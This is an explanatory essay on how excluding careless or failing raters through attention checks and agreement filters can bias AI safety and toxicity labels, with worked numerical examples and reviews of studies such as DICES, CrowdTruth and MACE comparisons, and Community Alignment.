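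Checks for contradictory answers also flag some people who aren't careless. In 2021, Blatte and Schaffner asked some respondents who had supported both raising and cutting police spending whether they had meant to, and 53% said yes. Some may have been defending a careless answer, but others may have had a reason for supporting both. If genuine transgender respondents contradicted themselves as often as the whole sample did, excluding everyone who did so would remove about a tenth of them.

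No record shows how transgender Americans voted, so the wider lead doesn't prove that the estimate became more accurate. But the votes reported by the people whose answers were most contradictory looked almost random, so removing them probably helped. The argument is much weaker for a safety project that has verified its raters' backgrounds, because almost all the minority raters it excludes will really belong to the group.

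## When does discarding reduce error, and when does it add error?

Careless raters bias an estimate when their labels differ, on average, from the ones they would have given if they had read the conversation. Suppose a project wants to know what share of a population finds a reply unsafe. The true share is p, a share e of the raters are careless, and careless raters mark "unsafe" at rate r whatever the reply contains. The project's estimate is then

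(1 − e)p + er = p + e(r − p)

so the bias from keeping everyone is e(r − p).

If the true share of "unsafe" labels is 26% and 10% of raters are careless and always tick "safe", the estimate is 2.6 percentage points too low. If the careless raters choose between "safe" and "unsafe" at random, it is 2.4 points too high. If they tick "unsafe" at the same rate as the true share, they cause no bias, however many there are.

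Recruiting more raters doesn't reduce the bias from careless answers, because the number of raters doesn't appear in the formula. Many researchers nonetheless treat these answers as noise that a bigger sample will average out. The bias is worst for rare harms. If only 2% of people would call a reply unsafe, 10% of raters clicking at random would raise the estimate to 6.8%.

Careless answers can also create patterns where none exist. Suppose 1,000 raters say whether a reply is biased and whether it contains misinformation. Among the 900 careful raters, 5% tick "Yes" to each question, with no link between the two, so about 2 tick "Yes" to both. Among the 100 who click at random, about 25 tick "Yes" to both. In total, about 27 raters would report both harms, three times the number expected by chance, and the project might conclude that raters who notice bias also tend to notice misinformation.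 *Careless Responding* warns that psychologists who fail to exclude careless participants will often get false or inflated findings, and that many psychologists, including experienced journal editors, underestimate the problem.

The case for discarding is therefore strong if careful raters who fail a check would have labelled the reply like careful raters who pass. Suppose a check catches a share c of careless raters and wrongly fails a share f of careful ones. The careless share of the remaining pool is

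e′ = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

and the bias becomes e′(r − p). This is smaller than before whenever c is larger than f. Even a poor check then reduces bias, as long as careless raters fail it more often than careful ones do. The trouble starts when the careful raters who fail have different opinions from those who pass.

### A pool with two groups

Suppose a project has 1,000 raters, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, in the same proportions as the population. If everyone read the reply carefully, 20% of group A and 50% of group B would call it unsafe, so the target is 26%. But 10% of group A and 20% of group B are careless and always answer "safe".

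Keeping all raters gives an estimate of 22.4%. The bias is −2 points in group A and −10 points in group B, or −3.6 points overall when the groups are properly weighted.

The project now uses a check that catches 80% of careless raters in both groups. It also fails 5% of careful raters in group A and 30% in group B, perhaps because its wording is harder for people reading in a second language.

| | Group A | Group B |
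|---|---|---|
| Raters at the start | 800 | 200 |
| Careless raters removed | 64 | 32 |
| Careful raters removed | 36 | 48 |
| Careless raters left | 16 | 8 |
| Careful raters left | 684 | 112 |

Discarding everyone who fails gives an estimate of 23.5%, closer to the target than before, even though the check disproportionately removes members of group B. About 1.0 point of the remaining error comes from the 24 careless raters who passed. The other 1.5 points arise because group B's share of the pool fell from 20% to 14.6%. Reweighting, which counts each remaining member of group B more heavily to restore the group's original share, removes those 1.5 points and gives 25.0%.

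The check in this example catches more careless raters than surveys have found easy checks to catch. A check closer to those results, which catches 16% of careless raters and fails 1% of careful ones in both groups, would move the estimate only from 22.4% to 22.8%.

So far, we have assumed that the 48 careful members of group B who failed the check had the same opinions as the rest of their group. Suppose instead that 70% of them find the reply unsafe. This could happen if the reply mocks recent immigrants, who may also be the people in group B most likely to misunderstand the wording of the check. Group B's average is still 50%, so only about 41% of its 112 remaining careful raters call the reply unsafe.

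| Method | Failing unrelated to opinion within B | Careful B raters who fail object more |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Keep everyone | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Discard | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Discard and reweight | 25.0% | 23.4% |

Discarding is now no better than keeping every rater, even though it removes four-fifths of the careless ones. Reweighting helps less than before because it gives extra weight to the members of group B who object least.

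With these numbers, discarding without reweighting does worse than keeping everyone if more than 69% of the wrongly failed members of group B object to the reply. Reweighting raises that threshold to 82%.

A project would find it hard to tell which column of the table it is in, because the same number of people from each group fail in both. The discarded labels could provide a clue. In the first case, 30% of the group B raters who failed called the reply unsafe, compared with 47% of those who passed. In the second case, the figures are 42% and 39%. Careless raters who always tick "safe" should make the unsafe rate much lower among those who failed than among those who passed, so a high rate among those who failed suggests that the check is removing sincere objections. This works only if the project has some idea of how its careless raters answer.

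*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* recommends adjusting for anything that affects both attention and the answer. In the first case, that means adjusting for group membership, which the project team knows. In the second, the team would also need to know which raters are recent immigrants, or whatever else distinguishes the raters who were wrongly failed, and few teams would think to ask.

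### The cost of having fewer raters

Discarding also makes an estimate noisier. In the first version of the example, discarding and reweighting raises the standard error from about 1.3 points to 1.5. That increase is small compared with the reduction in bias, from 3.6 points to 1.0. If we combine bias and standard error as in the Orange County survey, the typical error falls from 3.8 points to 1.8.

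Discarding can increase error when the pool is small. With 30 raters in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 7.4 points if every rater were kept and 8.7 after discarding, and the typical error would rise from 8.3 points to 8.8. The two methods have the same typical error at around 50 raters per reply, far more than the three to five that most rating tasks use. With so few raters, discarding may add more error for a single reply by losing careful raters than it removes by excluding careless ones, unless the project replaces the people it removes.

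When a project estimates a model's overall unsafe rate by averaging over thousands of replies judged by different people, most of the noise cancels out, but the bias remains because careless raters tick "safe" on every reply. Discarding labels is therefore easier to justify for an overall rate than for the label on one conversation. Discarding can still be expensive. Lundmark and colleagues, whose exclusions removed 40% of their data, point out that paying people who fail also wastes money.

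### When the reply affects who fails

The calculations so far are all about one reply. A more serious problem arises when a project compares two models and the check uses questions about their replies, because one model's replies may cause different raters to fail than the other's.

Suppose 200 raters each judge a reply from model X, and 200 similar raters each judge a reply from model Y. In each group, half the raters are lenient and call 10% of replies unsafe, while the stricter half call 30% unsafe. These rates are the same for both models, so each model should have 20% of its replies labeled unsafe.

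After each label, the raters answer a question about what the chatbot wrote. Everyone who read model X passes, but half the strict raters who read model Y fail because its prose is muddled. Perhaps the strict raters are strict because they belong to a community that the replies often discuss, and many of its members read English as a second language. If the project discards the labels of everyone who failed, model Y is left with 100 labels from lenient raters, 10 of them unsafe, and 50 from strict raters, 15 of them unsafe. In total, 25 of the 150 labels are unsafe.

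Model X scores 20% and model Y scores 16.7%. Y looks safer because its writing is harder to understand. A developer that used these labels to choose between models, or to train one, would reward muddled writing.

This is post-treatment selection, the same error that made the factory-farming documentary seem persuasive in the earlier example. The careless raters it is meant to remove usually do less damage to a comparison. If the same share e is careless for both models and answers in the same way, keeping everyone changes the gap between the models' true rates, pX and pY, to

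(1 − e)(pX − pY)

If 10% of raters are careless, a true gap of 10 points between models would shrink to 9. Keeping these raters makes the gap smaller without reversing it, as long as they would have reacted to the models much as the others did if they had paid attention. Discarding raters based on their answers to a question about the replies can create a gap where none exists or reverse a real one.

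Political scientists have studied this error in experiments that randomly show people different material. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that random assignment makes the groups similar in every respect, including traits nobody measured, but selecting people by something the material affected makes the groups differ. In their basic model, the resulting bias is the effect of an unmeasured trait on the answer, multiplied by the difference in that trait between the people kept in each group. In the example of the two models, the trait is strictness. Strict raters are half of those kept for X and a third of those kept for Y, a difference of one sixth. Their rate of calling replies unsafe is 20 percentage points higher than that of lenient raters, and one sixth of 20 points is the 3.3-point gap between the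 models.

The bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and a larger sample won't reduce it. It is also common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, researchers selected participants based on something the experiment could have affected, or adjusted for it statistically. In about a quarter of the 75, they dropped participants or analysed only some of them on this basis.

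To show how bad the bias can be, Montgomery and colleagues asked 1,234 people in 2017 whether they would vote to keep a judge, Allison Eid, on the Colorado Supreme Court. They told half of them that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee for the United States Supreme Court. The sample leaned Democratic, and this information reduced support by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But when they looked only at people who placed Eid's politics close to their own, the same information seemed to raise support by 0.26.

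The reversal came from a change in who felt close to Eid. People who learned about Trump's interest thought Eid was more conservative, so those who felt close to Eid were more conservative too. They were compared with more moderate people who had heard nothing about Trump. Perceived closeness isn't an attention check, but a question can change the mix of raters in the same way if a reply affects who passes it.

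### Equal failure rates are no safeguard

Checking that raters fail equally often for both models does not rule out this problem. Suppose that half the lenient raters also fail the question about model X, perhaps because its replies are full of slang they don't know. Now 25% of raters fail for each model. Discarding their labels leaves 50 lenient raters and 100 strict ones for X. X then scores 23.3% while Y still scores 16.7%, which doubles the false gap.

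Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove the general point with a simpler case. It has three types of people in equal numbers, and the experiment doesn't affect their answers. The first type always answers yes and passes the check only in condition A. The second always answers no and passes only in condition B. The third always answers no and passes in both. Two-thirds of people pass in each condition, but among those who pass, 50% answer yes in condition A and none do in condition B.

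Aronow and colleagues also found signs of the problem in real data. They repeated a 2013 experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino in which people read an article about a possible strike on an Al Qaeda nuclear laboratory. The article gave a nuclear strike a 90% chance of success and a conventional strike 90%, 70% or 45%. People were then asked whether nuclear weapons would be equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective than conventional ones. The original researchers had dropped everyone who chose the wrong description, but Aronow and colleagues kept them.

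Failure rates were similar in the 90% and 45% conditions, at 6.4% and 7.5%. But women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the 90% condition and 63.7% in the 45% condition. About 2,700 participants were spread over five conditions, so these percentages of women are probably based on only around 40 people each and are imprecise. Even so, the difference between them is hard to explain by chance.

Keeping everyone also changed one of the results. The original study found that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional strike became less likely to succeed. In the full sample of the new study, support was almost the same whether the conventional strike had a 70% or a 45% chance of success. Aronow and colleagues explain that the people they would have dropped saw the "moderate" gap between 90% and 70% as large. Many of them may have read the numbers correctly but disagreed with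 the researchers about what counts as moderate. A safety project could likewise discard raters who understood the conversation if its comprehension question asks whether a chatbot gave a "mild" or a "strong" warning.

Sometimes researchers want to know only about people who would pass in every condition. Aronow and colleagues show how to calculate the highest and lowest values consistent with the data for this group. In the original example of the two models, 25% of raters failed for Y, so up to 50 of the 200 people who judged X would have failed if they had judged Y instead, but nobody knows which ones. X's unsafe rate among the other 150 could be anywhere from zero, if those 50 include all 40 people who called X unsafe, to 26.7%, if they include none of them. Model Y's rate among people who would pass for both is 16.7%, so the data aren't enough to tell which model these people consider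 safer.

A rating project can avoid this uncertainty by having the same people judge both models, which survey experiments seldom allow, and keeping only those who passed the check for both models. In the example, X and Y would each score 16.7%. The comparison would be fair, but it would apply only to people who can follow Y's prose.

### When the check measures what people already believed

A comprehension question can also measure opinions people held before reading. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (Varaine, 2022) describes an experiment in which people read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity and then said which it had described. Their answers to this seemingly factual question partly reflected what they already believed about the economy, and dropping those who failed produced support for a hypothesis that was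 probably false.

Suppose 1,000 people read each story, half of them already pessimistic about the economy, and neither story changes anyone's mind. Everyone whose beliefs match the story passes the comprehension check, but only 60% of the others do, because some skim the story and answer from what they already think. In each condition, 800 people pass. After those who fail are discarded, pessimists make up 62.5% of the decline condition and 37.5% of the prosperity condition. Any attitude more common among pessimists will then look like an effect of the story about decline.

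The same could happen if a project asks raters whether a chatbot encouraged the user to take more medicine. A rater who distrusts chatbots may assume that it did. This rater will pass the check if the chatbot did encourage the user and fail if it didn't. The project would then keep more distrustful raters for a model that gave this encouragement than for one that didn't, and would exaggerate the difference between the two models.

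What raters read may affect whether they pass an attention check, even when the check is unrelated to the material. In an experiment reported in YouGov's *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?*, seeing political content raised the failure rate on an attention check by about 3.4 percentage points. If hostile or upsetting conversations have a similar effect, discarding raters who fail will remove more raters for a model that produces more such conversations, and those raters probably won't be a random selection.

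Researchers still drop people in this way. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of how people react when crowdfunding projects disclose their use of AI, excluded 52 participants who failed a manipulation check. It also reports an analysis of the full sample, a sensible precaution because it can reveal whether the conclusion depends on the exclusions. The researchers had already recruited only people born in the United States who spoke English as their first language, to rule out differences in comprehension and cultural background. A safety project that restricted its raters in the same way would lose many of the people whose reactions it may need to know about.

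### Testing attention beforehand

Kane, Velez and Barabas developed the mock vignettes described earlier to address post-treatment selection. In *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias*, they recommend a passage that resembles the experimental material but doesn't affect people's views on its subject. One of their passages is about a dispute over scientific publishing.

Testing raters beforehand keeps comparisons between models fair, but it doesn't make the remaining raters representative. In the example of the two models, half the strict raters might still fail a mock vignette. The same half would fail whichever model they went on to judge, so both models would score 16.7%. Both estimates would be too low, because each model's true unsafe rate is 20%.

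Kane, Velez and Barabas suggest reporting the result for everyone, then showing how it varies with the number of questions people answered correctly. In one of their experiments, an argument against forgiving student loans reduced support by about 4 points among people who got all three questions wrong and by nearly 20 among those who got all three right. If the effect had been equally small at every score, inattention would have been a poor explanation for its size. A safety project could report the gap between two models in the same way, without choosing a pass mark.

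Asking questions beforehand may change how people respond to what comes next, as Blackwell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. They cite work in which some of these effects lasted for weeks. Kane, Velez and Barabas tested for this by omitting the mock vignette for a random part of their samples, and the experimental effects were similar with and without it. But their mock vignettes were deliberately bland, and a practice conversation about self-harm might well make raters more alert to danger in the next fifty conversations.

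Aronow and colleagues consider it sound to drop people who fail a check given beforehand if the aim is to learn about those who pass. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, aim to estimate the effect among people who are actually paying attention, which is harder. Because checks misclassify some people, keeping only those who pass can bias the estimate.

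One method uses three attention checks and discards nobody. Three pass-or-fail checks produce eight possible patterns of results, and the frequencies of any seven determine the eighth, so researchers have seven independent facts. They also have seven unknowns: the share of people who are attentive, and the chances that attentive and inattentive people pass each check. They can therefore solve for the attentive share without knowing who is attentive. Two checks would give them only three facts for five unknowns.

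Nakamura and Imai applied this to an experiment in which people read tips on spotting false news and answered three questions about them. Only 65.6% answered all three correctly, but an estimated 83.6% had taken in the tips. If that estimate is right, a rule requiring three correct answers would have excluded at least a fifth of the people who had taken in the tips.

One correction divides the effect in the full sample by the share of people who were attentive. In an experiment with 376 people, a news article that stressed public safety reduced support for allowing a Ku Klux Klan rally by 36 points, compared with one that stressed free speech. Among people who passed all four attention checks, the reduction was 40 points. The corrected estimate for attentive people was 48 points, so dropping those who failed a check seems to have closed only part of the gap between the full-sample and corrected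 estimates, although the margins of error overlap.

The method depends on strong assumptions. Among people with the same attention and measured traits, such as age, errors on one check must be independent of errors on the others. A small phone screen that causes errors on all three checks would violate this assumption. The material must also have no average effect on inattentive people. Lundmark and colleagues found that many experiments had detectable effects among people who failed a check, which may mean that this assumption is false or only that many of those people were attentive. In a safety project, the method can correct the estimated difference between two models' unsafe rates, because the careless raters' answers cancel out. To correct a single model's unsafe rate, the project would also need to know how often careless raters tick "unsafe".

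Like the practice exercises described earlier, a mock vignette can't show which later conversations a rater misreads or when the rater's attention lapses. In the surveys that Blatte and Schaffner studied, most of the people who contradicted themselves did so on only one of the two subjects, which suggests that many people are careless on some questions and careful on others.

A project still has to ask raters about the conversation itself to find misunderstandings, but it can do so without using their answers to decide whose labels to keep. In the example of the two models, all the raters understood X and a quarter failed to follow Y. The project should report this as a finding about Y, next to the unsafe rate of 20% for both models.

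## What happened when filters were applied to safety and toxicity ratings?

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 safety raters in DICES-350. They published the make-up of the pool before and after, which is rare, so subtracting one set of figures from the other shows who was removed.

The researchers chose the 19 raters to remove by hand, after everyone had finished rating. They don't say how many they removed for working too fast, for giving identical labels throughout, or for some other reason.

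| Group | Raters before | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine (Latino or Hispanic) | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Millennials | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |

The filter removed men at almost three times the rate of women. If Aroyo and colleagues had removed 19 raters at random, about 9.4 would have been men on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0. A random draw would include 14 or more raters of the same gender only about 4% of the time. But the table compares raters by gender, race and age, and there is about a 13% chance that at least one of three such comparisons would look this unusual. Even if the gap is real, the counts can't show whether more men were careless or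 more men worked fast.

The racial differences are even harder to interpret. The gap between Black and white raters amounts to one person. A random draw of 19 raters would include none of the 22 Latine raters only about 2% of the time, but it would miss at least one of the five racial groups about 9% of the time. Nineteen removals are too few to tell whether the filter was fair or quite unfair to one group.

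Filtering unbalanced the rater pool less than recruitment had. Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers in three age groups, but Generation Z made up 46% of the raters they recruited and 47% of those they kept after filtering. The share of men fell from 50% to 45%.

Removing raters could still have changed the share of "unsafe" labels substantially. Among the 104 raters who stayed, 33% of labels were "unsafe". The share for the full pool would be between 28%, if the other 19 never chose "unsafe", and 43%, if they always did. In DICES-990, the larger set, Aroyo and colleagues removed only 13 of 173 raters, so the filter could not have changed the share as much.

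Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, later used the 104 raters who remained after filtering to measure whether people agree more with their own demographic group than with outsiders. They divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else, so a result above 1 suggests that the group has a shared point of view. Careless raters usually lower agreement within their group, so the result can depend on which raters were filtered out.

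On one measure, Latine raters in DICES agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. The filter removed no Latine raters, so it can't have created this difference by removing Latine dissenters. If anything, removing careless raters from the other groups probably narrowed it.

### Three ways to score raters by agreement

Checking raters by hand is slow, so many projects instead use a program that evaluates raters using only their labels. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. Each method scores every rater, and a project can then remove those with the lowest scores.

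The simplest uses Cohen's kappa, the measure on which one of the TikTok raters scored 0.13. For each pair of raters,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 60% of conversations safe and 40% unsafe. They would agree 52% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 70% of the time, κ is 0.18 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.38. A rater's score is their average κ with the other raters.

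CrowdTruth makes some allowance for conversations that divide people. A rater's quality score is their agreement with the group's combined answer, multiplied by their agreement with other individual raters. Suppose 80 of 100 other raters call a reply safe. A rater who also says "safe" has a group similarity of 80 ÷ √(80² + 20²), or 0.97, while one who says "unsafe" has a similarity of 0.24. If the others split 55 to 45, the similarities are 0.77 and 0.63, so siding with the minority lowers a rater's score much less. Divisive replies also count for less in the total, and agreement with highly scored raters counts for more. Because these quantities depend on each other, the program recalculates them until they stabilize.

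The third method, Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), is a statistical model of how raters produce labels. Each item has one true label. On each item, a rater either gives that label, with probability θ, or "spams" by picking a label according to a personal habit. The probability that the rater gives label a is therefore

Pr(a) = θ × T(a) + (1 − θ) × ζ(a)

T(a) is 1 if a is the true label and 0 otherwise, and ζ(a) is how often the rater picks label a when spamming. The true labels are unknown, so the program estimates them together with each rater's θ and ζ. Projects can use θ, called competence, as the rater's score.

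In MACE, a rater can give a wrong answer only by spamming, so a careful rater who disagrees with the estimated truth on 30% of conversations can't have a θ much above 0.7. This simplification is deliberate and makes sense when each item has one correct answer, but much less so when a project wants to know how different people see a reply.

None of the three methods tests comprehension. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters mistook a friendly greeting in African American English for abuse. Because the 15 raters who knew the dialect well gave the minority answer, all three methods would tend to count that post against them and in favor of the raters who misread it.

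### Why removing more raters made things worse

To test these methods, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets that still contained the labels of careless raters. They considered 22 and could use only two. Many of the others had no record of who was careless, and some research teams had lost the labels of the raters they had removed.

One of the two was DICES-350, with its 19 flagged raters. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about their experiences of crowdwork, with 16 questions answered on a seven-point scale. The researchers who ran it had flagged 40 of the workers, or 19%, as careless.

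Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by each method and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the lowest-ranked. At each step, they checked how closely the removed raters matched the flagged ones, how much variety remained in the labels, and how far the average label for each item was from the average among unflagged raters. For comparison, they also removed raters at random.

A filter that removes nobody classifies 104 of the 123 DICES raters correctly (85%). Removing a rater improves that figure only if the rater is one of the 19 misclassified. Kappa and MACE beat removing nobody when they removed less than about 10% of raters, and did best at 2% to 4%, or around two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. In the Mechanical Turk survey, no method beat removing nobody at any threshold.

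For example, suppose a method gives its five lowest scores to careless raters, but its scores for the other 118 raters, 14 of whom are careless, are unrelated to carelessness. After five removals, the method has classified 89% of the pool correctly. Each rater removed after that has an 88% chance of being careful. After about 12 removals, just under 10% of the pool, the method is no more accurate than removing no one. A project that knew there were 19 careless raters and removed 19 people would remove about 12 careful ones.

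The careful raters that an agreement filter removes aren't a random selection, because their low scores come from disagreeing with others. Suppose 45 of the 104 careful DICES raters (43%) call a reply unsafe. If the filter removes 12 of those 45, the share falls to 36%. Removing 12 of the 104 at random would leave it at 43% on average.

All the methods eventually moved the average labels away from those of the unflagged raters. In the Mechanical Turk survey, the averages changed little until a method had removed about 5% of people. In DICES, CrowdTruth distorted the averages much faster than the other methods and reduced the variety of labels the most. Random removal largely preserved that variety, but it is useless for finding careless raters.

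Fleisig and colleagues conclude that projects should remove fewer than 5% of raters when they use these methods on subjective tasks. That is sensible advice for a pool like the one in DICES, but two datasets are too few to establish a general limit. The best threshold depends on how many careless raters stand out. If a quarter of a pool gave every item the same label, stopping at 5% would leave most of them in.

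The flags are also uncertain. The raters that Fleisig and colleagues call "gold spammers" were flagged in earlier manual reviews by Aroyo and colleagues, which combined labels, timing and attention checks. If those reviews removed some careful raters by mistake, a method that kept them would look worse than it was. The test measures how well each program reproduces a human reviewer's decisions, which are probably better than the program's but still fallible.

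### Careless raters can be very consistent

People often picture a careless rater as someone who clicks at random. Fleisig and colleagues looked at how varied each rater's labels were, using entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of the rater's answers with each label. Entropy is 0 for a rater who always ticks "safe" and 1.10 for one who chooses safe, unsafe and unsure equally often. It is about 0.84 for a rater whose answers match the overall mix in DICES, which is about 60% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

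Most flagged raters had entropies and scores much like everyone else's. The few who stood out, most clearly in DICES, had very low entropies, so their ratings were less random than those of careful raters. This makes sense for someone who wants to finish quickly, because clicking the same box takes less effort than varying the answers. But the DICES result partly reflects how raters were filtered, since Aroyo and colleagues removed some for giving every conversation the same label. A more convincing test would use careless raters identified without looking at their labels, for example from screen recordings.

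Fleisig and colleagues also replaced the flagged raters with simulated ones. When the simulated raters answered at random, all three methods worked well, and they worked best when they removed as many raters as there were careless ones. When the simulated raters always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa did worse than removing nobody. MACE identified all of these raters in DICES but failed in the Mechanical Turk survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so a rater who always chose it seemed reliable.

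Fleisig and colleagues explain that someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often. This explains CrowdTruth's failure better than kappa's. A person who always ticks "safe" agrees with a normal rater exactly as often as chance predicts, so their kappa is 0, which should put them near the bottom. With the real flagged raters in DICES, kappa did about as well as MACE. Kappa may have failed in the simulation because its formula divides zero by zero when two raters both tick "safe" every time, and the simulated pool contained many such pairs.

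In safety rating, always ticking "No" is the most dangerous form of carelessness because it hides harmful replies. An agreement filter may keep a rater who does this and remove a careful one who often sees harm that others miss. A project can find such careless raters more directly by checking for people who give the same answer every time, as Aroyo and colleagues did, provided that each rater has judged a good mix of conversations.

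### Political differences in removals

Agreement filters could also remove more people from one political group than another. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) applied CrowdTruth to two American datasets and removed everyone with a quality score below 0.1.

In the first dataset, 803 people rated the toxicity of 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. In the second, 726 people rated the offensiveness of 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

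| Raters removed | Toxicity data | YouTube data |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 12 of 232 (5.2%) | 9 of 262 (3.4%) |
| Democrats | 3 of 352 (0.9%) | 8 of 247 (3.2%) |
| Independents | 2 of 219 (0.9%) | 8 of 217 (3.7%) |

A random draw of 17 people from the toxicity data would include about 4.9 Republicans on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Fewer than one in a thousand such draws would include 12 or more. This is much stronger evidence of an uneven filter than the gender gap in DICES, but the YouTube data show no such difference.

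The number of raters per comment may be part of the reason. A typical YouTube comment had 19 raters, so someone with a minority view probably shared it with another rater. In the toxicity data, a typical comment had only three raters, and each person rated comments in common with at most four others. In a random group of three from that pool, a Republican would be the only Republican about half the time. But an independent would be the only independent slightly more often, and the filter removed only two independents. Being outnumbered therefore can't explain the gap unless Republicans' views of toxicity were also more distinctive.

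Another possibility is that more of the Republicans, or of the people who claimed to be Republicans, were careless. Agreement within the party gives some support for this. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.185 to 0.307 among Republicans after the filter removed 12 of them. If those 12 had held typical Republican opinions, removing them should not have raised agreement so sharply. Some increase was inevitable, though, because the filter removes people for disagreeing. The 12 may also have held sincere views that are unusual even among Republicans.

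The filter also reversed a finding about Republicans. Before filtering, they agreed with each other the least of the three groups. Afterwards they agreed the most, although the differences were then tiny. On the measure from Prabhakaran and colleagues, their score rose from 0.78 to 1.12, so they seemed to agree more with outsiders than with each other before filtering, and more with each other afterwards. A researcher could therefore report either that Republicans lacked a shared view of toxicity or that they had one, depending on whether 12 people were removed.

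In the YouTube data, the filter removed almost equal shares from each party, but its effects on smaller groups differed. Agreement rose from 0.167 to 0.305 among Democratic women and fell from 0.154 to 0.110 among independent women. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that CrowdTruth is designed to dissolve disagreement, so higher agreement after filtering is not evidence that the labels became more accurate.

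### Checks built from unanimous answers

A project can also make agreement part of its attention checks. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States whether each of 1,580 online posts was hate speech, and collected five labels per post from each country.

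Each person labelled 15 posts and faced four checks. Two were instructions to choose a particular label. The other two looked like ordinary posts, but Lee and colleagues had chosen them because all earlier raters, in every country, had given them the same label. Lee and colleagues kept only the labels from people who passed all four checks.

Checks that use posts that raters labeled unanimously look like the rest of the task, so nobody can pass them by searching for odd instructions. They also don't depend on one researcher's idea of the right answer or require a person in Singapore to guess what Americans find hateful. If 25 people in five countries all consider a post hateful, someone who disagrees has quite possibly not read it.

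But 25 matching labels don't prove that everyone agrees. If one person in twenty would sincerely give the other answer, 25 random people will still be unanimous about 28% of the time. So for some unanimous posts, a small minority of people will understand the post and disagree with the label, and the check will classify them as careless. The pass mark is also so strict that a single unexpected answer is enough to exclude a careful person.

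Lee and colleagues also replaced the hidden checks as the study went on, using new posts on which everyone had agreed. Those raters had already passed the earlier checks, so this process can gradually favour people who think alike, although the effect is probably small when the posts are clear-cut.

This bias makes one of the study's main findings more convincing. The checks should have made the countries look more alike, because people had to agree on the same posts to stay in the study. Yet the majority labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of posts, and those from Singapore and South Africa differed on 26%. The checks are unlikely to have created these differences and may have hidden others.

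The checks also failed to remove some misunderstandings, since a person can recognize an openly hateful post and still take a sarcastic one literally. Lee and colleagues attributed many of the disagreements to different readings of sarcasm and others to personal views on divisive topics.

People could also answer "I don't know". British raters chose this for 5.5% of posts from an existing, mostly American dataset and 8.9% of the posts that Lee and colleagues collected from the four other countries, including Britain. Unfamiliar references probably account for some of the increase. Lee and colleagues kept collecting until each post had five clear "hate" or "non-hate" labels from each country, so the final labels come from people who felt able to decide. Leaving out the "I don't know" answers discards much less than removing a rater entirely, but it could still hide the fact that many people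 did not understand a post.

### Quality checks on preference ratings

An attention check can test whether raters are reading without requiring them to agree on a sensitive question. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention checks used for Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 preference ratings from 3,603 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Raters chose the best of four chatbot replies and were told to rely entirely on their own opinions.

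In an attention test, only one of the replies was relevant to the user's request. For example, the user might ask for an essay for a school science project and receive an essay, a recipe, a joke and a reply about booking a cruise. A person who chooses the recipe almost certainly hasn't read carefully, whatever their politics or religion. The test can't detect subtler lapses, such as missing a factual error in an essay, but it should rarely fail people who read carefully.

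During training, Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more of these attention tests. The rule was lenient. Each person did ten training tasks, and 9.4% of all training tasks were attention tests, so the average person faced about one. If the tests were spread at random, only about a quarter of people would have faced enough of them to be removed. Each group of 500 raters from the same country and language also had to pass at least 85% of its tests overall before starting the main task.

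The other main check required raters to explain their choices in writing, and reviewers graded the explanations as low, medium or high quality. In the main task, Zhang and colleagues asked for explanations of 28% of choices and removed people who repeatedly wrote poor ones, copied text or seemed to be using AI. Across the project, they removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple checks, about one for every ten who contributed.

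This second check is more likely to remove careful people. Everyone had to write their explanations in English so that the same management team could review all five countries, even though most of the ratings concerned conversations in other languages. An Italian with a clear preference between two Italian replies could struggle to explain it in English, and a reviewer might then grade the explanation as poor even though the preference was sincere. Zhang and colleagues give no breakdown of the 350 by country, age or education, so it is unclear how often this happened.

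The paper explains why its sample didn't match the people who use AI in each country. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and many finished late or left their work incomplete. The English requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education. In the final sample, people with no more than a secondary education made up 7% to 17% of raters, depending on the country. In India, 69% of raters were men.

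These losses came from recruitment and task design, so adjusting the attention tests wouldn't have prevented them. When an older person gives up on a confusing screen, the project loses that person's preferences even though no filter discarded their ratings.

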